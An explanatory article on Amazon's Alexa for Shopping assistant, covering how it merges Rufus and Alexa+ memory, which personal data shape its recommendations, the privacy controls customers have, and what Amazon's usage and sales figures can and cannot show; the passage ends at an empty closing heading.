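# Personal data and personalization in Amazon's Alexa for Shopping

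## What Alexa for Shopping is and which data it brings together

Alexa for Shopping is Amazon's AI shopping assistant. It answers questions about products, compares them, tracks prices and fills a customer's cart. It works in the Amazon Shopping app, on Amazon's website and on the Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen. Amazon launched it in the United States on 13 May 2026 to replace an earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus. To tailor its answers, the assistant uses customers' purchases and searches, what they have told Amazon about themselves, and their conversations with Alexa, including those at home outside Amazon's online store.

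In its launch announcement, Amazon gave the example of a parent helping a daughter with a school science fair project. The parent discusses ideas with Alexa on an Echo speaker and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks in the shopping app for supplies for the project "that we talked about". The assistant recommends volcano supplies, although the request does not mention a volcano, and they arrive that evening. This works only if the store can access a record of the conversation at home and match it to the same customer. Because the project is the daughter's, a record under the parent's login also concerns a child.

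The volcano example is Amazon's own illustration of its product, and there is little evidence from outside the company. When the assistant launched in Germany in November, Schock (2026) wrote in *Alexa für Shopping startet in Deutschland* that he had no independent tests and had to treat the description as the manufacturer's claims.

### Rufus and Alexa+ before the merger

Rufus was a chatbot in Amazon's store that answered customers' questions about products in a chat window. Amazon released it in beta in February 2024 and extended it to all US customers on 12 July 2024, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Rufus drew its general knowledge from Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews, the questions and answers that shoppers post on product pages, and the wider web. Its knowledge of the individual customer came from that person's shopping activity on Amazon, according to Amazon's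 description of the chatbot. On 18 November 2025 Amazon announced a large set of upgrades to Rufus, including automatic buying at a target price and "account memory", which let it use retained information about the customer.

Alexa+ is a home assistant, the version of Alexa that runs on large language models, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots. People use it by voice or text on Echo devices, in the Alexa app and at Alexa.com. It controls lights and music, coordinates family events, makes reservations and answers questions, so its information about people came largely from household conversation. In February 2026 Amazon made it free for US members of Prime, its paid subscription programme. People could also shop with Alexa+, and Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* explains how to search for products by name or price, ask about deals and put supplies for a camping trip on a list.

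By the spring of 2026, Amazon had two assistants for shopping in the same store, Rufus and Alexa. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told the trade publication Modern Retail that they "seemingly can do similar things" and that it made sense to have just one. Amazon was still adding to Rufus at the start of May, when it extended the price history to a full year and announced Scheduled Actions, which runs shopping tasks on a timetable or when a condition is met. On 13 May, it merged Rufus into Alexa.

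Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* found Alexa for Shopping very similar to Rufus in practice, since it mostly packaged features that Amazon had already been testing or releasing. The visible differences were a new icon and a more prominent place in the search bar. The larger change for personal data was that a wider range of conversations could now inform recommendations.

### What "shared memory" means

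Amazon describes the merged product as one assistant with "shared memory". According to Amazon's customer help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant remembers conversations across the website, the shopping app, Echo devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Something a customer mentions in one place can affect an answer in another.

Conversations on an Echo inform shopping on Amazon, and browsing, purchases and chats in the store inform Alexa elsewhere. The launch announcement gives a further example of each. In the first, a customer uses an Echo Show to research detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. When the machine later breaks down, the customer types only the error code into the shopping app, and the assistant gives troubleshooting tips for the right make. In the second, a customer sets a price alert for a laptop in the app. A few days later an Echo announces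 that the price has dropped, and the customer buys the laptop by voice. Anyone within earshot of the speaker could also learn about the laptop, which would be a problem if it were a gift for them.

Alexa shares its memory across all these places, but what it can do varies. A customer who asks the store's assistant to set a timer or turn on a lamp may have to continue in the Alexa app or at Alexa.com. The memory is tied to the logged-in profile, which is one person's separate space within a shared Amazon account. How well profiles separate people depends on who uses which login on which device.

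"Shared memory" describes what customers experience. Amazon does not explain on its help page where it stores the information or how long it keeps it, so customers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether deleting something in one place removes it from another. PPC Land notes that information could in theory have passed between the store and the speaker before May 2026, but that it was split between two separate products. PPC Land thinks the merger gives Amazon a more complete customer profile to use commercially.

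### Who can use it, and where

In the United States, anyone signed in to an Amazon account can use the assistant for free, without a Prime membership, an Echo or the Alexa app. Customers open it with the Alexa icon in the bottom bar of the shopping app or at the top of the website. The search system also recognises questions typed into the app's main search bar, which Alexa for Shopping can then answer. Echo Show owners can browse the full Amazon store by voice or touch. Tate (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* that Amazon added text messages in November 2026, at first by invitation and only in the United States.

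The assistant has left the United States. By December 2026 it was in at least nine other countries, though not everywhere in the same form. Amazon announced a beta for selected customers in the United Arab Emirates in September. Most of the other launches came within three days in November:

- **11 November:** Mexico, according to Ramírez (2026), in *Alexa para Compras llega a México*, and Italy, according to Sky TG24's *Alexa per lo Shopping arriva in Italia, cos'è e come funziona* (2026).
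- **12 November:** Germany and Austria, as Schock reported; Canada, as Blake (2026), in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*, reported; Türkiye, in beta, according to Webrazzi's *Amazon'un yapay zeka destekli alışveriş asistanı Alexa ile Alışveriş Türkiye'de kullanıma sunuldu* (2026); and Japan, where Amazon renamed the existing Rufus, according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026).
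- **13 November:** France, by the date in Le Recul's *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France*, described a free service for all signed-in customers that learns their habits.

The data that Alexa for Shopping brings together can differ by country. In Canada, what people tell Alexa on an Echo can carry over to the store and back, as Blake reported from an email Amazon sent him. For Germany and Austria, mobiFlip's *Alexa für Shopping* (2026) lists past orders, personal preferences and conversations with Alexa+ among the things the assistant can use. The beta in the Emirates started with less, and Amazon promised to connect the store more closely with Alexa devices "in the months ahead". A customer in Dubai therefore could not count on the volcano example working at launch.

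Alexa+ and Alexa for Shopping are easy to confuse, but they are separate products, and Alexa+ has its own list of countries. Amazon (2026) lists the United Kingdom, Spain, India, Brazil and Australia among the countries where it has released Alexa+, but its stores there may not have Alexa for Shopping. A customer in one of these countries can check by updating the shopping app and looking for the Alexa icon in the bottom bar.

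### How many people use it

Amazon publishes large user numbers that cover different periods. The most recent comes from its third-quarter results in October 2026. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported it along with comments by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

| Customers | Period covered | Product in that period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
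| 250 million | 2025, up to the third-quarter results in October | Rufus | Amazon |
| Over 300 million | The whole of 2025 | Rufus | Amazon |
| Over 350 million | 12 months to September 2026 | Rufus, then Alexa for Shopping | Amazon |
| Over 400 million | 12 months to October 2026 | Rufus, then Alexa for Shopping | Constantin |

More than half of the period covered by the 400 million figure came before the May launch. Amazon has since applied the new name to the old product's history too, dating the launch of Alexa for Shopping to February 2024 in the feature guide it updated on 29 October 2026. Somebody who asked Rufus a single question in December 2025 would therefore be included in the total. Subtracting 300 million from 400 million does not give the number of new users, because both periods include the last weeks of 2025. The figures show that the store's assistant has a very large audience,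 but they do not show how many people have received a recommendation that drew on a conversation at home. That number must be smaller, since many customers own no Alexa device and most countries got the merged assistant only in November.

Amazon has a clear commercial reason to make the assistant more personal. It credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales in 2025, and Jassy told analysts that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not. This difference does not measure how much the assistant increases spending, because people planning an expensive purchase have more reason to ask for help.

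### Three kinds of data

The information behind a recommendation reaches Amazon in different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

**Observed data** are records of what a customer did, such as orders, searches and pages viewed. An order for dog treats, for example, is an accurate record of the purchase, whatever the customer's reason for buying them.

A **stated preference** is something the customer told Amazon about themselves by typing, speaking or filling in a form, such as "I have a dog with a chicken allergy, so show me treats without chicken." The customer chose to share it and knows that Amazon has it.

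An **inferred detail** is information about the customer that Amazon's systems derived from other data and the customer never stated. For example, the systems might infer from several orders of dog treats that the customer owns a dog. The inference may be wrong, because the treats could be for a neighbour's dog. The customer also may not know that it exists.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in real conversations. Amazon writes that Alexa "has learned" which dishwasher the customer in its example owns. Ownership is a stated preference, in the sense used here, if the customer said "my Bosch dishwasher", but an inference if the customer only asked which pods suit a Bosch machine. That inference would be wrong if the customer was asking for a parent or a tenant. The troubleshooting tips would be the same in either case, so the customer could not tell from them whether ownership had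 been stated or inferred.

The range of data the assistant receives has also widened since May. By late October, US customers could ask it to manage baby and wedding registries, change recurring deliveries, look into an unfamiliar charge or track a refund. They could also upload photographs and have it read a handwritten shopping list. A registry or a photo of a stained rug gives Amazon information that an ordinary product search would not, and customers who share it to get something done may not think of it as telling Amazon about themselves.

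### Separate controls for separate data

Amazon has separate controls for raw records, the details it has saved about a customer, and the data it uses for advertising. Changing one does not necessarily change the others.

Raw records include orders, searches and conversations. Conversations appear in the Alexa history, a log of voice recordings, transcripts, typed requests and Alexa's replies. According to Amazon's help page, the log also includes chats with the shopping assistant. Orders and browsing are part of the store's own records, so clearing the Alexa history does not delete a customer's purchase records.

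Saved details are the preferences customers state and the information Amazon infers about them, which it stores to personalise shopping. Examples are family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. Customers can see and change these details by asking the assistant what it knows about them, or on a page called About You. Removing the saved detail "has a dog" does not remove the record of an order for dog treats. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* noted at the launch that the whole experience relies heavily on Amazon keeping shopping and conversation history across devices.

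Amazon has separate settings for advertising. It distinguishes recommendations from interest-based ads, which are chosen using data about the customer's interests, though both may appear on the same screen. PPC Land reports that Amazon began charging advertisers for sponsored prompts on 25 March 2026 and extended another advertising format to Alexa+ on the Echo Show two weeks later. *About Alexa for Shopping* refers customers to the Alexa history and Amazon's general privacy notice, but does not mention the advertising settings. A parent who wanted to erase the data about the volcano would have to look for the conversation in the Alexa history, for any note about the daughter's interests in the saved details, and for the choice about ads in the advertising settings.

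## How purchases, preferences and conversations become a recommendation

Amazon describes the data behind its recommendations in several places, and no single list is complete. Its post about the About You page lists five inputs: purchases, searches, items saved to Lists, product reviews the customer has written, and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. The same post gives an example outside these five, in which a customer mentions to Alexa on an Echo Show that a sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, and Alexa for Shopping can then suggest flour and fermentation tools.

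According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa also uses voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests, along with the customer's notes, calendars and emails, attachments sent to Alexa, and information from linked accounts with other companies. Amazon presents file sharing as a feature of Alexa+, so customers still on the original Alexa can share less with it.

### Which way each input travels

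| Input | Where it starts | Use in the store | Use by Alexa elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Store, or by voice through Alexa | Yes | Yes |
| Searches and pages viewed | Store | Yes | Yes, for browsing |
| Items in the cart | Store | Yes, for deals | No example |
| Lists | Store or Alexa | Yes | No example |
| Reviews the customer wrote | Store | Yes | No example |
| Chats with the store's assistant | Store | Yes | Yes |
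| Uploaded photos | Store | Yes | No example |
| Conversations on Echo devices and in the Alexa app | Alexa | Yes | Yes |
| Notes | Alexa | Yes | Yes |
| Calendars, emails and attachments | Alexa | No example | Yes |
| Linked accounts with other companies | Alexa | No example | Yes |
| Music | Amazon Music | No example | Yes |
| Books, video and audiobooks | Kindle, Prime Video, Audible | Announced in November 2025 | Yes, to resume an audiobook |

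"No example" means that Amazon's launch announcement, its About You post and the Alexa FAQs describe no such use, not that Amazon rules it out. The FAQs cover Alexa wherever people use it, including on Amazon's website, so their wording would allow a school's email about a science fair to influence what the store suggests, but whether this happens is unknown.

Amazon's launch announcement gives an example of the store using a note, saved as a reminder on a speaker, to choose products. A customer asks Alexa on an Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July. A couple of weeks before the date, the customer opens the shopping app and asks for help with gifts. According to Amazon, the assistant then suggests building sets and action figures that suit the child's age and will arrive on time.

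In November 2025 Amazon announced that the assistant would also remember activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible "in the coming months". The About You post of May 2026 does not mention those services, so a US customer cannot tell from it whether a film watched on Prime Video affects what the assistant recommends.

Much of this exchange is new. Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of Conversational Shopping, told GeekWire that customers used to start shopping in one place and start over in another because Rufus and Alexa did not share memory or context. That may have changed before the launch. Three weeks earlier, in April, Amazon was already telling customers in a Rufus panel that it would save helpful information as they chatted with "Rufus or Alexa", according to screenshots described by PPC Land (2026).

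Apart from personalizing recommendations, Amazon may also use shopping conversations with Alexa to improve the systems that help all customers search for products. An answer about sourdough flour could therefore slightly affect other customers' searches, and About You would not show this.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a customer once told the assistant that their dog is allergic to chicken, and now types "Which treats are good for training my dog?" into the shopping app's search bar. Amazon's systems have to recognise the question, choose a model, retrieve stored information about the dog, find products and write a reply. Most public information about these steps describes Rufus. The launch announcement for Alexa for Shopping names no models. ZonGuru, which sells software to Amazon sellers, assumes that the Rufus engine still runs under the new name.

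| Step | Disclosed by Amazon | Inferred by outsiders | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a question | The app's search bar detects questions; Rufus had a query planner | A one-word search can also bring up the assistant | Whether the same planner serves the search bar |
| Choosing a model | A router picks among several models | Saved details affect the router's choice | The router's rules; the models in use since the merger |
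| Retrieving details and orders | The system supplies order history with the question, or the model fetches it | None of note | How the system selects among saved details |
| Finding products | Sources include the catalogue, reviews and live store data; remembered details count | Products whose listings mention a saved interest do better | The weight of each signal |
| Writing the answer | Text appears in pieces while store systems fill in data | The assistant sometimes names the detail it used | When it uses a detail without naming it |

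**Recognising the question.** A customer can also speak the request, which Amazon transcribes and then handles as if the customer had typed it, as its *About Voice Shopping* explains. The best account of the next stage is *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It describes a "query planner", a model that worked out whether a customer had typed keywords or a question in ordinary language and helped retrieve the right material. "Dog treats" would be keywords, and the question about training would be ordinary language. Rufus could not start its answer until the planner had finished, so AWS limited the planner to 300 milliseconds during the Prime Day sale of 2024.

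**Choosing a model.** In November 2025 Amazon said that a "real-time router" chose among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Amazon Nova and a custom model built on its knowledge of the store, balancing capability, speed and answer quality. In a technical post that month, Amazon's engineers explained that a smaller, faster model can report the wattage of a drill, while gift ideas for somebody's mother need more reasoning, several turns of conversation and perhaps a web search. The dog question probably lies somewhere between these examples, but nobody outside Amazon can say where the router would send it. DEJAN's *Rufus*, a reconstruction of the system from Amazon's own publications, lists the router's policy among the things that are not public. PPC Land writes that routing now also takes account of who is asking, but its only evidence is that Amazon saves details about users.

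**Retrieving details and orders.** Amazon's engineers described two ways of giving a model personal information. If the system can tell that a question concerns past orders, it includes the order history in the first request to the model, which avoids extra calls and makes errors less likely. In other cases, the model can call a tool when it needs more information. The treats question does not ask about past orders, so the second route seems more likely, and the model would have to look up the dog's allergy or receive it in some other way.

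Amazon does not explain how the system picks the allergy out of everything it has saved. *Shopping Companion* (2026), a research system from Alibaba, shows one possible method. When a customer searches for a product, its model first searches the customer's old conversations. It can open a whole session or summarise those from a range of dates, and it must state the customer's preferences before it moves on to products. Such a system can miss an allergy if a search for "training treats" does not bring up the conversation that mentions it. For the same reason, Alexa may write an answer without using a detail saved on the About You page, so the owner of an allergic dog still has reason to read the ingredients.

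Rufus used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant material before the language model writes a reply. *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, published by Amazon Science in October 2024, lists the catalogue, reviews and the store's own data services as sources. By late 2025 the assistant could also query live databases and draw on publications such as *Good Housekeeping*. According to Amazon, the store as a whole uses reviews, price, availability, delivery speed and return rates, as well as browsing and shopping history, to help customers find suitable products. Most of these signals describe the product, so an item that matches a customer's preferences could still rank low because it is out of stock or many customers return it.

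**Writing the answer.** The customer sees the beginning of the reply while the model is still writing the rest. The model also writes layout instructions, and Amazon's systems fill in data from the store, a process that Amazon Science calls "hydration". Personal details can change the text even when the product stays the same. Amazon says that if a customer has mentioned a golden retriever that sheds and asks about a Roomba, the assistant will stress how well the vacuum cleaner picks up pet hair. According to Amazon, some product pages have a "Why you might like this" link that opens an explanation based on the customer's shopping preferences. This is one of the few places where a customer can look for the reasoning behind a suggestion, though a language model's explanation is not a record of what the system did.

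The exchange about treats then becomes another input. Amazon may save a new detail from it, such as that the dog is in training. Amazon has not published its instructions for deciding what to save, but *MemRerank* (2026), a research project from outside the company, shows what such instructions can look like. Its model processes a customer's past purchases one at a time and records at most three general preferences from each. It has to merge preferences as patterns emerge, and it may record only what the purchase directly supports. For example, an order for chicken-free treats would support "buys chicken-free dog treats" but not "has a dog with an allergy".

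### Rules and models behind the store's recommendations

Much of what a customer sees in the store appears without any conversation, in rows of products on the home page and elsewhere. The most precise public account of how Amazon chooses these products is an audited description of how it profiles consumers, which the company must file under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law on large platforms. The version dated 5 March 2026 describes two techniques for the European store (Amazon, 2026). It predates the US merger by about ten weeks and covers another region, so it may not match what US customers see today.

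In **rules-based profiling**, Amazon writes a rule about behaviour and shows certain content to customers who meet it. Its example is a home-page row with a title such as "Based on your purchase trends", for people who have made a certain number of purchases in one category within a certain time. With invented numbers, such a rule might be:

*If the customer has placed at least 3 orders for dog treats in the past 90 days, show the row of new pet products.*

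The row appears once a customer has three orders, whether the treats are for their own dog or a neighbour's.

In **model-based profiling**, a statistical model uses signals such as past purchases and the last item viewed to estimate what the customer is most likely to want to see. Amazon's example is using earlier purchases and reading history to estimate the probability that a customer will buy a currently popular book. For pet products, the model might estimate probabilities of 0.30 for a dog lead, 0.22 for a dog bed and 0.04 for a cat tree (again, invented numbers), and the store would show the lead first. The model doesn't apply a threshold. One more order for dog treats might raise the lead's probability slightly, and the customer could not trace the suggestion to any single purchase.

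The European description lists inputs that the American posts leave out, including the customer's name and address, returns, and device data such as settings and identifiers. Amazon says it does not use third-party data for this profiling. It keeps the resulting profiles for no more than 13 months, although it can keep the underlying purchase records longer.

Amazon says some personalised rows involve no profiling. The store can show products because the customer put them on a wish list, or because other people often buy them with the item on the screen. A water bowl shown next to a bag of treats may therefore not reflect anything Amazon has inferred about the customer.

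The American assistant uses conversations, but the European list has no separate entry for them, although "other information that customers actively provide" might cover chats in the store. Amazon also states that, for this profiling, it infers only which types of new products or services might interest a customer. The details saved in the United States go well beyond that and include family members, pets and dietary needs. Rules and models of this kind probably still produce many of the store's recommendations, but the assistant adds a layer that the March document does not describe. Consent also differs because European rules restrict how Amazon may combine data from different services.

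### The dishwasher error code

In the dishwasher example from Amazon's launch announcement, personal data fills a gap in the request. The customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" and does not give the make. Manufacturers assign their own meanings to such codes, so without the make an assistant would have to ask or guess. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The customer asks Alexa+ on an Echo Show about the best detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher.
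2. Amazon keeps a connection between this customer and a Bosch machine.
3. Some time later, the search bar in the shopping app passes the message about E07 to the assistant, although it is a statement and not a question.
4. The assistant retrieves "Bosch" and looks up E07 for that make.
5. It replies that the code signals a drying problem and suggests things to try before calling a technician. A reset solves the problem.

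Amazon has disclosed the first, third and fifth steps in the story, but it does not explain the second and fourth, which use the personal data. It might have saved the detail "has a Bosch dishwasher" during the conversation about pods, or it might have kept only the conversation and searched it when the error message arrived. A customer could find the saved detail on the About You page, but might find nothing there if Amazon kept only the conversation.

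Even if the assistant names the right make, that information could have come from an order for a Bosch filter rather than the conversation at home. To narrow down the source, a customer can ask the assistant which dishwasher they own and how it knows, then look for the purchase in their orders and the conversation in their Alexa history. These checks are needed because the assistant's own explanation may be wrong.

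Retained facts also go out of date. If someone replaced the Bosch last spring with a Miele from a local shop, Amazon has no reason to change its record, and the assistant could explain a Bosch code to a Miele owner. When a wrong answer would cost money, it is safer to include the make and model number in the question.

### Sunscreen at $10

A second example from the launch announcement uses personal data as a condition. Scheduled Actions, the feature that carries out shopping tasks later, accepts an instruction to add a particular sunscreen to the cart if its price drops to $10 and the customer has not purchased it in the last two months. Written as logic, this is:

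*Add to cart if (price ≤ $10) AND (orders for this sunscreen in the past two months = 0).*

Both parts must be true. The first needs only the product's price, and the second needs the customer's order history. Neither depends on an estimate of what the customer likes.

Suppose the sunscreen's price drops from $12 to $9.80 on 15 July and stays there until the end of August. On 15 July, the two-month period goes back to 15 May. The table shows how the instruction applies to three invented customers.

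| Order history | Price at or below $10? | No purchase in two months? | Result on 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana last ordered it on 20 April | Yes | Yes | Add |
| Ben last ordered it on 1 June | Yes | No | Do not add |
| Cleo ordered it on 10 June and returned it a week later | Yes | Depends on whether a returned order counts | Unclear |

Ben's case tests whether a system uses order history, because a system that looked only at the price would still make the right decision for Ana but would wrongly add the sunscreen to Ben's cart.

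His case also shows that "drops to $10" is ambiguous. By 2 August his last order is more than two months old, and the price is still $9.80. If the phrase means that the price is $10 or less, both conditions are now true and the sunscreen should go into his cart. If it means the moment the price falls to that level, that happened on 15 July, when his last order was too recent, and nothing should happen until the price rises above $10 and falls again. Amazon does not say which reading its software uses.

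Cleo has no sunscreen at home, so she would probably want it. But under a literal reading of her request, she did purchase it within two months. The wording can also fail to match what a customer wants if they bought a different size of the same product, or bought a bottle at a pharmacy, where Amazon has no record of it. A customer can avoid some of these mismatches by wording the request more exactly, for example "if I haven't ordered any size of it since 15 May, not counting returns", and asking the assistant to repeat the conditions before saving the task.

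Amazon has made public part of how the checking works. Its engineers wrote that, for price alerts and automatic purchases in Rufus, the AI could create a record in a separate service, and "traditional software" then managed the record and acted on it. If Scheduled Actions work the same way, which Amazon has not confirmed, a language model interprets the shopper's sentence once and ordinary code tests the conditions after that. If the model misunderstood the sentence, the error would repeat every time the code ran.

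An error here does little harm, because the sunscreen goes into the cart and the customer still has to check out. An instruction to *buy* at a set price is riskier. In November 2025, Amazon said such purchases for Prime members used their default payment method and address. Its engineers said the order was placed within 30 minutes of the price reaching the target. Requests stayed active for six months, and customers could cancel an order free of charge within 24 hours. Anyone trying out a complicated condition would be safer starting with the cart.

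### Do saved details change the ranking of identical searches?

Many sellers believe that two people who type the same words now see different products because of what they have told the assistant. PPC Land reported the claim in April 2026 from a LinkedIn post by Vanessa Hung, chief executive of the consultancy Online Seller Solutions. In the example, two people search for "storage bins" and get different products because one has told Rufus about three children and a small apartment, and the other about a minimalist home office. Hung said the search itself stays the same while the system compares products with a saved identity.

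The evidence for this was a set of screenshots showing a box where customers can describe themselves and Amazon's promise that "We will use these details to improve your personalization and shopping recommendations." The screenshots establish what Amazon intended, but they do not include two sets of results for storage bins. The storage bin example appears to illustrate how Hung thought the system worked.

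ZonGuru reports that in early June its chief executive, Jon Tilley, typed "swingball", the name of a garden game, into Amazon's search bar. Before any ordinary results page appeared, the assistant recommended the pickleball version "given your pickleball interest". Two pickleball editions came first in the personalised suggestions. According to ZonGuru, the assistant based this interest on a pickleball set in his purchase history.

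This is decent evidence that a personal detail affected the wording of the answer. It is much weaker evidence that the detail affected the order of products, because nobody ran the same search from an account without the pickleball set. The pickleball version might sell well enough to come first for everyone. The interest also came from a purchase, so the search doesn't show what effect a stated preference would have had. Both companies also sell to people worried about their rankings.

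The details that Alexa for Shopping saves about a customer may affect Amazon's ordinary search results as well as the assistant's suggestions. In November 2025, Amazon said that the assistant considers remembered details "while generating answers and product search results", and that it will put organic tomatoes first for a customer who prefers organic produce. "Product search results" may refer only to products that the assistant finds, but the phrase does not exclude the ordinary results page. ZonGuru, which distinguishes between the two, therefore goes too far when it writes that nothing Amazon has published connects the saved profile to ordinary rank. The About You post also mentions that customers could already edit their browsing history "to customize their search results", so observed data influenced search before the saved details existed. It is still unclear whether adding one saved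 detail, with everything else equal, moves products on the ordinary page, and by how much.

A controlled test would have to isolate that one detail. Researchers could open a group of new accounts with the same delivery area, device type and membership, and no orders or searches. They would enter "I have three kids and a small apartment" in a randomly chosen half of the accounts. They would then search for "storage bins" from all the accounts at the same moment and record the ordinary results, the assistant's suggestions and any paid placements separately.

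Identical accounts may still see different results because stock and prices change and Amazon runs experiments, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose two accounts without the detail share, on average, 8 of their top 10 products. If an account with the detail and one without it also share 8, the detail has made no visible difference to which products appear. If they share only 5, and this holds across many pairs and repeated searches, the detail has probably changed the results. The researchers would also compare the order of the shared products. As further checks, a search unrelated to children, such as one for AA batteries, should show little effect, and removing the detail should make the results similar again.

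A customer can do a simple test of whether a saved detail affects recommendations by searching, removing that detail and repeating the search. One changed result would prove little, because the customer doesn't know how often results change when no detail is removed, and the first search may have affected the second.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this kind on Amazon's live store. The closest work, *MemRerank*, tested offline whether preferences extracted from earlier purchases helped a system choose from a fixed pool of candidate products. Fixing the pool removes the effects of stock, prices and advertising that make the live store hard to study. But the researchers used their own system, so the results don't show whether a storage bin will rank higher on Amazon when a parent of three mentions the children.

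## Deciding what to let the assistant know

Customers determine much of the information the assistant will have before they open it, by choosing where to talk to Alexa and what to mention. Amazon's help page for the assistant doesn't describe a setting that keeps conversations on an Echo from being used in the store. For customers who do not want Amazon to use certain information, "like sensitive personal data", Amazon's advice is "do not share it with Alexa". Customers therefore have to rely on their own habits, and four are realistic.

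| Approach | What it costs in convenience | What Amazon still receives |
|---|---|---|
| Share freely, at home and in the store | Nothing | Orders, searches, stated preferences and every conversation with Alexa |
| Share only shopping facts, such as sizes and appliance models | Explaining the background again when it affects a purchase | Orders, searches, those facts and anything Amazon infers from them |
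| Use the assistant in the store, but keep household talk away from Alexa | Repeating in the store what the family discussed at home; less help from Alexa with planning and reminders | Orders, searches and chats in the store |
| Shop without the assistant | Comparing products and finding old orders by hand; no scheduled purchases | Orders, searches, pages viewed, lists and reviews |

Amazon receives a customer's orders and searches in all four cases, because they come from using the store. It has used AI there for more than 25 years, beginning with book recommendations, and does not need the assistant to personalise what customers see. Constantin reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued in October that the company's own assistant has an advantage over outside shopping agents because it already has a customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details, which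 they lack. A customer who wants to keep a purchase out of that history has to buy the product somewhere else.

Sharing only shopping facts is harder than it seems, because people explain themselves when they ask for help. A customer who writes "I need a quiet blender because the baby has finally started sleeping" also reveals that there is a baby in the family and that it has only recently started sleeping. The box where customers can describe themselves encourages such details. According to screenshots quoted by PPC Land, its text read "You can tell us anything about you" and suggested hobbies, family and pets.

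Keeping household talk away from Alexa depends on everyone in the home, and it applies to phones, tablets and televisions with Alexa as well as the Echo. A family could still use the speaker for timers and lights, which reveal little, and take questions about recipes, homework and symptoms elsewhere, because those reveal a good deal.

The app's main search bar can also bring up the assistant, so not tapping its icon isn't enough to avoid it altogether. It helps to type plain product names and ignore the suggestions. Shoppers who avoid the assistant can still use some of its useful features, such as a product's price history, because these are also on the product page.

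### Amazon's case for joining the data

Amazon's main argument is that customers should not have to repeat themselves. Amazon's Rajiv Mehta told Axios that the company wanted customers' conversations to carry over between devices to reduce repeated searches and questions. He told GeekWire that customers should not have to think about where they began a discussion with Amazon.

Amazon also promises recommendations that suit the shopper better. In its example from November 2025, a parent has mentioned two sons, aged five and eight, who love sports. When the parent later asks for holiday gifts, the assistant suggests age-appropriate books about famous athletes and sports games for the Xbox. Without the stored details, the parent would have to give the boys' ages and interests again, or look through gifts meant for older children.

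The value of letting the assistant remember a fact depends on the fact. In Amazon's volcano story, shared memory saves the parent from typing "homemade volcano". In the dishwasher story, it may save a walk to the kitchen to read the label. Memory is more useful for facts that a customer needs often or cannot easily recall, such as their size in a particular brand of shoe or the model number of a water filter. Most of these facts are mundane. A diagnosis or a divorce is far more sensitive, and few people need to mention one regularly when they shop. Someone who shares only shopping facts can therefore get most of the convenience.

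Amazon's remaining argument, that customers get one place to manage their preferences, is only partly right. One set of saved details is easier to check than two assistants' separate memories, but the conversations behind those details still have their own controls.

### What the sales figures can and cannot show

The best-known evidence that the assistant helps is Amazon's October 2025 announcement that shoppers using Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Amazon has also given the figure as "60%+". In February 2026 Jassy put it at "about 60%", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*.

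A gap of that size can appear even if the assistant has no effect at all. Suppose that some visitors to the store have already decided to buy and others are browsing. Ready buyers make a purchase on 20% of visits and browsers on 5%, with or without the assistant. Ready buyers have more reason to ask detailed questions, so they make up 60% of the visits in which somebody uses the assistant and 25% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they produce Amazon's figure:

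| Per 100 visits | Purchases by ready buyers | Purchases by browsers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 60 × 20% = 12 | 40 × 5% = 2 | 14 |
| Without the assistant | 25 × 20% = 5 | 75 × 5% = 3.75 | 8.75 |

Fourteen is 60% more than 8.75, and the whole difference comes from who opened the assistant. If the people who asked for help were undecided, the comparison would instead understate the assistant's effect. Amazon could measure that effect by hiding the assistant from a random group of customers and comparing everyone in that group with everyone else, including people in both groups who would never have used it.

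Amazon's estimate of added sales is more ambitious, because "incremental" sales are supposed to be ones that would not have happened without the assistant. Jassy put them at over $10 billion a year in October 2025. Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, explained that the estimate is based on "downstream impact", an internal measure that tracks purchases for seven days after a customer uses the chatbot. If a customer asks about running shoes on Monday and buys a pair on Saturday, the purchase falls within that period. Amazon also needs to estimate how many such customers would have bought the shoes anyway, and it has not given that estimate in its announcements, including when it later raised the 2025 total to nearly $12 billion.

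Amazon announced the 60% and the $10 billion in October 2025, a few weeks before it introduced account memory and more than six months before it joined Rufus to Alexa. Neither figure can therefore show that letting the store use a conversation from the kitchen helps. The 50% difference in spending per order that Jassy reported after the merger has the same weakness as the 60%. Constantin also reported that customers' interactions with the assistant grew 570% in a year, though Amazon had meanwhile put the assistant into the main search bar.

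Even a proven rise in sales would benefit Amazon first. Smith cites a Business Insider report on internal planning documents that projected Rufus would indirectly add more than $700 million to operating profit in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027. Those projections included revenue from ads in the chatbot's answers. Customers would learn more from figures on returns, time spent searching, or whether people were still happy with a purchase months later.

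### A remark in the kitchen, used in the store

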